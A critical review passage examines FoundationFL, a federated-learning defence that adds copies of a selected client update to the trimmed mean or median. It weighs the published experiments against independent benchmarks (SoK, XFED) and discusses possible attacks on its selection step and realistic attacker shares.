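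Other papers on defences make the same strong assumption about what the attacker knows. *ProDiGy* (2025) lets malicious clients collude with full knowledge of the rule and the honest updates, and *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* includes a worst-case attacker who knows every local model and the details of the paper's defence. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), however, calls full knowledge a strong and impractical assumption. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), which presents an attack on Krum, the trimmed mean and two other rules, says that controlling several clients and knowing the server's rule are demanding requirements.

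But an attack on the selection step would need much less than full knowledge. Suppose the honest values for each parameter are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and honest training raises about half of the parameters and lowers the rest. The attacker sends values $3\sigma$ from the honest mean, against the direction of honest training. In a large model with 80 honest clients, this update scores about 1.3 times as high as a typical honest one. The attacker can estimate the mean and $\sigma$ by first training honestly on the malicious clients' own data. The Trim attack already requires estimates of the largest and smallest honest values, which largely determine FoundationFL's scores.

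With 20 malicious clients, the median would then be about $1.5\sigma$ from the honest mean in every parameter, compared with $0.32\sigma$ without copies. The trimmed mean would be off by about $1.6\sigma$ instead of $0.42\sigma$, and larger malicious values would increase this further. (If the server in fact copies the lowest-scoring update, as some of the experiments suggest, the attacker would instead try to match the maximum or minimum vector.)

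Real secrecy would require randomness, but under the Trim attack with 20 malicious clients among 100, choosing the client at random gives a larger average shift than the plain median. The median's average shift is $0.17\sigma$ when the server copies an honest update and about $1.5\sigma$ when it copies a malicious one. A random choice is malicious in a fifth of the rounds, so the overall average is about $0.44\sigma$. For the copies to reduce the shift, the server must pick a malicious update in fewer than about 11% of rounds, and the published proof does not address how often it picks one.

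Even copies of an honest update can be harmful, as in the mimic attack, where five copies gave one honest client six times its usual weight. FoundationFL's server gives the chosen client 51 times the usual weight.

The effect of adding copies of one client's update depends on whether the server's choice of client changes from round to round. Suppose 11 honest clients send +1 and nine send −1, and the server adds ten copies of one update. The median then equals the copied value. If the server chooses a client at random each round, the median averages 0.1 over time, which is the honest mean. If it keeps choosing a client that sends −1, the result is the same as under a mimic attack with ten malicious clients. An attacker can influence this choice without being copied, as the malicious client did in the original five-client example.

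As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an attack aimed at FoundationFL's selection step or a fix for that step. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, distinguishes attacks that require knowledge of the aggregation rule from those that don't. The two attacks that Fang and colleagues call adaptive do not exploit the scores. One makes small changes to honest updates, and the other adjusts how much a malicious client enlarges a backdoored update. The full method also withstood the Krum and Scaling attacks, in which the server evidently copied malicious updates, but neither attack was designed to exploit that copying.

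## What the experiments show

In its creators' own tests, FoundationFL beat almost every rival, usually by a wide margin. But those tests left out some of the strongest defences and an attack that one of the creators had helped design. In two independent comparisons, neither of which included FoundationFL, the median often performed as well as much newer rules, and the ranking of defences depended heavily on the set-up.

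### FoundationFL's main results

Fang and colleagues used six datasets. Three were the image sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 clients each. The others were customer purchases (Purchase, 40 clients), smartphone sensor readings of daily activities (HAR, 30 clients), and celebrity photographs that the model sorts into smiling and not smiling (CelebA, 20 clients). By default, 20% of the clients were malicious.

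The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST data were moderately heterogeneous. Each client belonged to one of ten groups, and an example went to the group matching its label with probability 0.5 and otherwise to one of the other nine. Fang and colleagues describe HAR, Purchase and CelebA as heterogeneous by nature. They don't say how they divided CIFAR-10 among the clients or how many copies the server added for it.

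Fang and colleagues ran 12 attacks. Seven appear in all the main tests: flipped labels, random (Gaussian) vectors, Trim, Krum, Min-Max, Min-Sum and the Scaling backdoor. They tested ten competing rules. Seven were the plain average, the trimmed mean, the median, and versions of the last two that used either GAS or random synthetic updates. They tested the other three, Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME, only on MNIST.

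The table gives percentage error rates under the Trim attack, which damaged the trimmed mean more than any other attack did on five of the six datasets. The first column of figures shows the error rates for plain averaging without an attack.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Trimmed mean | Median | GAS + trimmed mean | FLAME | FoundationFL + trimmed mean | FoundationFL + median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
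| MNIST | 5 | 27 | 23 | 29 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18 | 47 | 35 | 50 | – | 19 | 18 |
| HAR | 5 | 26 | 16 | 35 | – | 8 | 9 |
| Purchase | 17 | 47 | 48 | 70 | – | 21 | 24 |
| CelebA | 23 | 48 | 46 | 48 | – | 23 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22 | 79 | 84 | 90 | – | 25 | 24 |

The most striking results are in the CIFAR-10 row, where the model was ResNet-18, a much larger network than the others. The trimmed mean and the median had error rates close to the 90% expected from random guessing. Adding copies brought both rules within three percentage points of the error rate of plain averaging when nobody attacks.

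Results under the other attacks were similar. Across all six datasets and all seven attacks, FoundationFL's error was at most seven points above that of plain averaging without an attack. Without an attack, its error was within one point of plain averaging's, while the trimmed mean and the median used alone had errors up to eight points higher.

FoundationFL also stopped backdoors. Besides the Scaling attack, Fang and colleagues tried DBA, in which each malicious client plants a different piece of the backdoor pattern, and Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. None succeeded on more than 3% of the targeted inputs on any dataset. Almost all of the improvement over the standard rules came from CIFAR-10, where the same attacks succeeded 84% to 99% of the time against the trimmed mean and the median. On the other five datasets, those two rules already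 kept the success rate at 12% or below without any copies.

Fang and colleagues report one figure for each setting, rounded to a whole percentage point, and give no measure of variation across repeated runs. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but most gaps in the table are far larger.

### More attackers, fewer labels and more clients

In further, harder tests on MNIST, FoundationFL with the trimmed mean had an error of 6% under the Trim attack when 30% of clients were malicious. With 45% malicious clients, the error was at most 12% under every attack, whether FoundationFL used the trimmed mean or the median. The defence broke down at 50%, as one would expect without an honest majority, and the error under the Krum attack rose to 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median.

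The 12% error with 45% malicious clients is surprisingly low. Of the server's 150 inputs, 45 are malicious if it copies an honest update and 95 if it copies a malicious one. In the second case, the median returns a malicious value wherever the attackers agree with one another. The low error therefore suggests that the server rarely copied a malicious update. This is hard to reconcile with the ablation in which the server used the selected update alone, because the error there was 91% under the Krum attack with only 20% malicious clients. Fang and colleagues don't report how often the server selects a malicious client, which would settle the question.

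In another test, each client held only four of the ten digits. Under all seven attacks, FoundationFL's error stayed at or below 9% with the trimmed mean and 11% with the median. Without FoundationFL, the Trim attack raised the error to 42% for the trimmed mean and 58% for the median, while the plain average, which has no defence, had an error of only 13%. The copies probably help here partly by repairing damage that the robust rules themselves cause on heterogeneous data.

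The largest test had 1,000 clients, and the server randomly selected 30% of them in each round. FoundationFL's error was 5% with the trimmed mean under every attack, and between 5% and 7% with the median. Without FoundationFL, the error reached 28% with the trimmed mean under Min-Max and 38% with the median under Trim. Random selection makes the share of attackers vary from round to round, which could have been a problem for FoundationFL, but the share varies little with 300 clients per round. Defense would be much harder with only ten clients per round, and Fang and colleagues did not test samples that small.

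### What the tests leave out

Bucketing and NNM would have been the most informative comparisons, because they also keep a standard aggregator and change its inputs. Fang and colleagues didn't test either of them, or momentum. Their experiments therefore support the claim that standard aggregators can be strengthened, but don't show that adding copies is the best way to do it.

GAS is the only rival of this kind in the tests, and its results look odd. When attackers sent random vectors on CIFAR-10, GAS with the trimmed mean had an error of 80%, compared with 26% for the trimmed mean alone and 72% for the plain average. GAS discards the 20 clients whose updates lie furthest from the aggregated pieces. Random vectors with a variance of 200 in each parameter are much longer than honest updates, so GAS should have removed all of them and averaged the 80 honest updates. The tested version seems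 to have behaved differently from the published method, so FoundationFL's lead over it is weak evidence that FoundationFL is better than GAS.

The experiments also leave out FLTrust. It needs clean data, which is a good reason not to rely on it, but a comparison would have shown server operators how much protection, if any, that data adds.

The most important attack missing from the FoundationFL paper's experiments is PoisonedFL, which the paper cites as evidence that newer rules remain vulnerable. Minghong Fang co-wrote the papers on both. The closest test used MPAF, in which fake clients pull the global model towards a model of the attacker's choice in every round. FoundationFL's error was 5% with the trimmed mean and 6% with the median, compared with 23% and 29% for the same rules alone. This is encouraging, but PoisonedFL also adjusts the size of its updates to how the global model responds.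 By the calculation in the section on synthetic updates, adding copies of a random honest update would roughly halve the median's shift under a steady push from 20% of clients. That would slow an attack that always pushes in the same direction, but would not stop it.

FoundationFL kept the error at 6% under each of the two attacks that Fang and colleagues call adaptive. Both come from *A Little Is Enough*, which appeared about six years before FoundationFL, and neither exploits FoundationFL's scores.

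The untargeted attack tested by Fang and colleagues is described as making small changes to honest updates, but the changes may have been large. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the attack's formula, as reproduced in the benchmark *SoK*, gives a shift of about 0.29 standard deviations in each parameter. If honest values are normally distributed, this moves the median by 0.29 standard deviations and the plain average by only 0.06, so the median should suffer more. In the tests, however, the plain average ended with an error of 90% and the median with 17%. Large malicious updates would produce that pattern, because the trimmed mean and the median remove them easily. Fang and colleagues don't state the size of the perturbations they used.

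Some of the other attacks were too weak on CIFAR-10 to test any defence. The Krum, Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks raised the error of the plain average only from 22% to 23%, so withstanding them isn't evidence that FoundationFL is robust. Xie and colleagues found that Min-Max raised the plain average's error to 95% on the same dataset, but their federation was larger and sampled its clients, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The evidence for FoundationFL on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the Trim attack and the backdoor attacks.

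The most revealing test of all would have been an attack aimed at the selection step, which the convergence proof doesn't cover.

### Standard and newer rules in an independent benchmark

*SoK* tested the rules that FoundationFL builds on, but not FoundationFL itself. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data. Clients either take a single training step per round or train for several epochs before sending an update. Together these choices make 2,040 settings.

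Eight of the attacks are model poisoning attacks, which aim to lower accuracy, and the other seven are targeted. The table shows mean results in per cent for plain averaging and some of the defences. The first three columns of figures give accuracy under model poisoning, where higher is better, and the last two give the success rate of targeted attacks, where lower is better.

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, non-IID only | Targeted, MNIST | Targeted, CIFAR-10 |
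|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 34.5 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
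| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 63.9 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 59.9 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the median did about as well against model poisoning as DnC and slightly better than FLAME. With non-IID data, the median and the geometric median beat DnC and FLAME. Only FLTrust did better, and it has the advantage of a clean dataset that matches the clients' data. These results are good evidence that newer rules without clean data don't reliably improve on the old ones.

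The newer rules clearly lead on MNIST, but the benchmark made 24 of 50 clients malicious there, compared with 4 of 20 on CIFAR-10. Krum requires $2f+2$ to be smaller than $n$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients and $n$ is the total number of clients. The MNIST setup doesn't meet this condition because both values equal 50.

The trimmed mean seems to have performed poorly because of a bad choice of $c$. Trimming 24 values at each end would have left only the two middle values, whose average is the median. But the median was more than 13 points more accurate than the trimmed mean, so the benchmark must have trimmed fewer values than there were attackers, leaving malicious values in the average. A real server could make the same mistake because it doesn't know $f$, but the MNIST figure is still a poor guide to how well the rule can perform.

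Bucketing came last by a wide margin, but the test was very unfavourable to it, so the result is weaker evidence against this way of strengthening old rules than it looks. With buckets of two, 24 attackers among 50 clients contaminate about 18 of the 25 buckets on average. On CIFAR-10, attackers contaminate about 37% of the buckets, while the proof for Krum allows less than a quarter. *SoK* also describes bucketing as applying the aggregator within each bucket, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues average within each bucket and apply the aggregator to the averages. If the code follows *SoK*'s description, the benchmark tested a different method.

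The results for targeted attacks are more of a concern for FoundationFL. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum kept the success rate below 10%, while the trimmed mean and the median, the two rules to which FoundationFL adds copies, gave hardly more protection than plain averaging. Fang and colleagues likewise found that backdoors usually succeed against both rules on CIFAR-10, and report that adding copies reduces the success rate to 3% or less. Such a large improvement on the rules' weakest point needs confirmation from another group.

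Averages over attacks also overstate how robust every defence is, because a real attacker can pick the attack that works best. On CIFAR-10 with IID data and one training step per round, accuracy averaged 74.4% under *A Little Is Enough* and 74.7% without any attack. Including such weak attacks raises a rule's average without testing its robustness.

DnC performs well but requires considerable computation. In a test on MNIST, it took 735 times as long as plain averaging, while Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and the geometric median took 15 to 53 times as long. FLAME and FLTrust were among the faster of the effective newer rules.

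### An attack without coordination

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, compare old and new rules under an attack in which the malicious clients never communicate. Each one trains honestly to obtain $g$, then shifts the result by a distance $\mu$ in the opposite direction:

$$g' = g - \mu\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The malicious client must choose $\mu$ without seeing any other client's update, so it estimates $\mu$ from the global models that the server sends out. For each parameter, it takes the median change between successive rounds and adds four times the median absolute deviation of those changes, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. This method assumes that the global model's past steps indicate how large a deviation the server's rule has been accepting.

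The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost with 20% malicious clients. "Highest" is the largest loss under any attack tested, including Min-Max, Min-Sum, *A Little Is Enough*, MPAF, PoisonedFL and two versions of XFED. SignGuard and FreqFed are newer rules. SignGuard groups updates by the signs of their values, and FreqFed analyses them by frequency.

| Rule | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, highest | CIFAR-10, XFED | CIFAR-10, highest |
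|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 12.5 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 36.1 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 81.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 80.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

On MNIST, the trimmed mean, the median and Multi-Krum lost far less accuracy than any of the newer rules that work without clean data. Mouri and colleagues also tested the older rules more severely, because they ran the attacks of Fang, Cao and colleagues, which target particular older rules, only against those rules. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum did best after FLTrust, but the trimmed mean lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. The older rules are therefore not safe, and these results support strengthening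 them more than leaving them as they are.

The main limitation of these two tests is that their data were IID, so honest updates lay close together, as the standard rules assume. The ranking might be quite different if each client held only a few labels.

XFED's figures for the trimmed mean agree well with those of Fang and colleagues, even though the models and the data distribution differ. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the Trim attack raised the trimmed mean's error by 21 points on MNIST and 54 on CIFAR-10, while the largest losses in XFED's comparison are 21 and 52 points. Fang and colleagues therefore probably did not make FoundationFL look good by choosing an unusually weak baseline.

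In the FoundationFL tests on MNIST, FLAME was the best of the competing rules, with an error of at most 17% across seven attacks. However, an attack outside that set lowered its accuracy by 79 points. Good results against seven known attacks are evidently a poor predictor of how a defence will handle another attack, and this applies to FoundationFL as well.

Results for PoisonedFL show most clearly how much depends on the experimental set-up. Xie and colleagues report that it raised FLTrust's error on MNIST by about 85 points, while Mouri and colleagues measured a loss of only 7 points. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the figures are 55 and 3.5 points respectively. One possible reason is that the attack accumulates a bias over many rounds, and Mouri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests lasted only 255. Another is that IID data make malicious updates harder to conceal. Comparing error rates across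 papers without checking such details can easily reverse the ranking of two defences.

FoundationFL appears in some later work by other groups, such as Gong and colleagues' tests of their attack on ranking-based training. It failed in those tests, but clients in ranking-based training don't send parameter changes, so the failure is weak evidence about how FoundationFL performs in the setting Fang and colleagues designed it for.

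### How many attackers are realistic

Nearly all of these results come from experiments in which at least 20% of the clients are malicious. The practical ceilings for phones in Shejwalkar and colleagues' paper are far lower, at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Fang and colleagues follow that paper's set-up in their test with 1,000 clients, which they describe as a production system, but they keep 20% of the clients malicious. That is 200 times the ceiling for data poisoning and 2,000 times the ceiling for model poisoning. They also cite the paper to dismiss 50% malicious clients as impractical, although its argument applies equally to 20%.

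Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is good enough in practice. They accept that coordinating hundreds of thousands of hacked phones would be very difficult, but argue that an attacker doesn't need to coordinate them. Malware could infect phones through a malicious app or a corrupted software update, detect when a phone takes part in federated learning, and alter its updates independently of the others. They cite malware such as Triada and Joker, which operated unnoticed on Android phones.

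This removes the need for coordination, but the attacker still has to infect the phones. In their example of a federation with a million members, 20% is 200,000 infected devices, whereas the ceiling for model poisoning is 100. The malware would also need enough control of each phone to interfere with the training software. Their tests on MNIST go down to 1% malicious clients, and at 5% the attack broke five of the newer defences. But 1% is a hundred times the ceiling, so the experiments don't show that plain averaging fails at the levels Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

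XFED's scenario is about phones, but most of its experiments use a moderate number of clients that all take part in every round, as in a federation of companies or hospitals. Mouri and colleagues say that such organisations are well protected and that breaking into several of them is extremely difficult. They also simulated a federation of 50,000 clients, with 500 selected in each round, and XFED still outperformed the other attacks against most aggregation rules.

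The argument about break-ins does not cover members that are themselves dishonest. A company that shares a model with its competitors may have a reason to make it worse and needs no malware to do so. In a federation of 20, like the one in the CelebA test, one such member is 5% of the clients. FoundationFL's experiments are more relevant to this case than to phones, although four dishonest members out of 20 would still be a lot.

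If attacks are rare, how well a defence performs without an attack matters more than how well it performs under the worst one. This may be where FoundationFL has its most practical advantage. On CelebA with no attack, replacing plain averaging with the trimmed mean or the median raised the error from 23% to 31%, and adding FoundationFL's copies brought it back to 23% or 24%. An operator who expects few attacks would probably not accept an eight-point increase in error, but might accept an increase of one point or less.

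Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust for servers that can collect a small, trusted dataset, but note that its performance depends heavily on the balance of classes in that dataset. On the Purchase dataset, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as they made the trusted data more biased. For servers without trusted data, they recommend Multi-Krum, provided that fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. Both are existing rules, and Multi-Krum dates from 2017.

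### When clients only mislabel their data

Data poisoning is more realistic than model poisoning because the attacker doesn't have to change the training software. The theorem in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* favours plain averaging on heterogeneous data, which suggests that a server facing only mislabelled data might not need a robust rule, whether standard or new.

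Fang and colleagues included an attack of this kind in their tests, so their results can be used to check the idea. Malicious clients replaced each label $y$ with $M - y - 1$, where $M$ is the number of labels, so on MNIST a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. The table gives the percentage error rates when 20% of clients were malicious.

| Dataset | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median | FoundationFL + trimmed mean | FoundationFL + median |
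|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| MNIST, four labels per client | 27 | 31 | 32 | 8 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21 | 29 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| HAR | 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Purchase | 32 | 28 | 32 | 20 | 23 |
| CelebA | 33 | 33 | 32 | 23 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 32 | 30 | 23 | 25 |

The plain average did better than both standard rules on Fashion-MNIST and in the four-label test, the most heterogeneous split of MNIST, which is consistent with the theorem. It did worse than both on HAR, and in the other tests the differences were small or went in both directions. The theorem is therefore a reason not to assume that a robust rule always helps, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is safer in general.

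FoundationFL beat the plain average in all seven rows, and in the four-label test it reduced the error from 27% to 8%. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only how the worst-case error grows with heterogeneity and the share of attackers. Two methods can both have the best possible order of growth and still differ greatly in practice. If other groups reproduce these figures, there will be a strong argument for adding the copies even where attackers can only change labels.

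Accuracy is also the wrong measure when the attacker wants a backdoor, because the rule with the highest accuracy can let the most backdoors through. In one part of *SoK*, with non-IID MNIST data and a single training step per round, plain averaging kept a mean accuracy of 94.7% under the seven targeted attacks, compared with 74.9% for the median and 75.7% for Krum. But the attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against plain averaging and about 39% of the time against the other two. Some of these attacks also enlarge the malicious updates, so they go beyond mislabelling.
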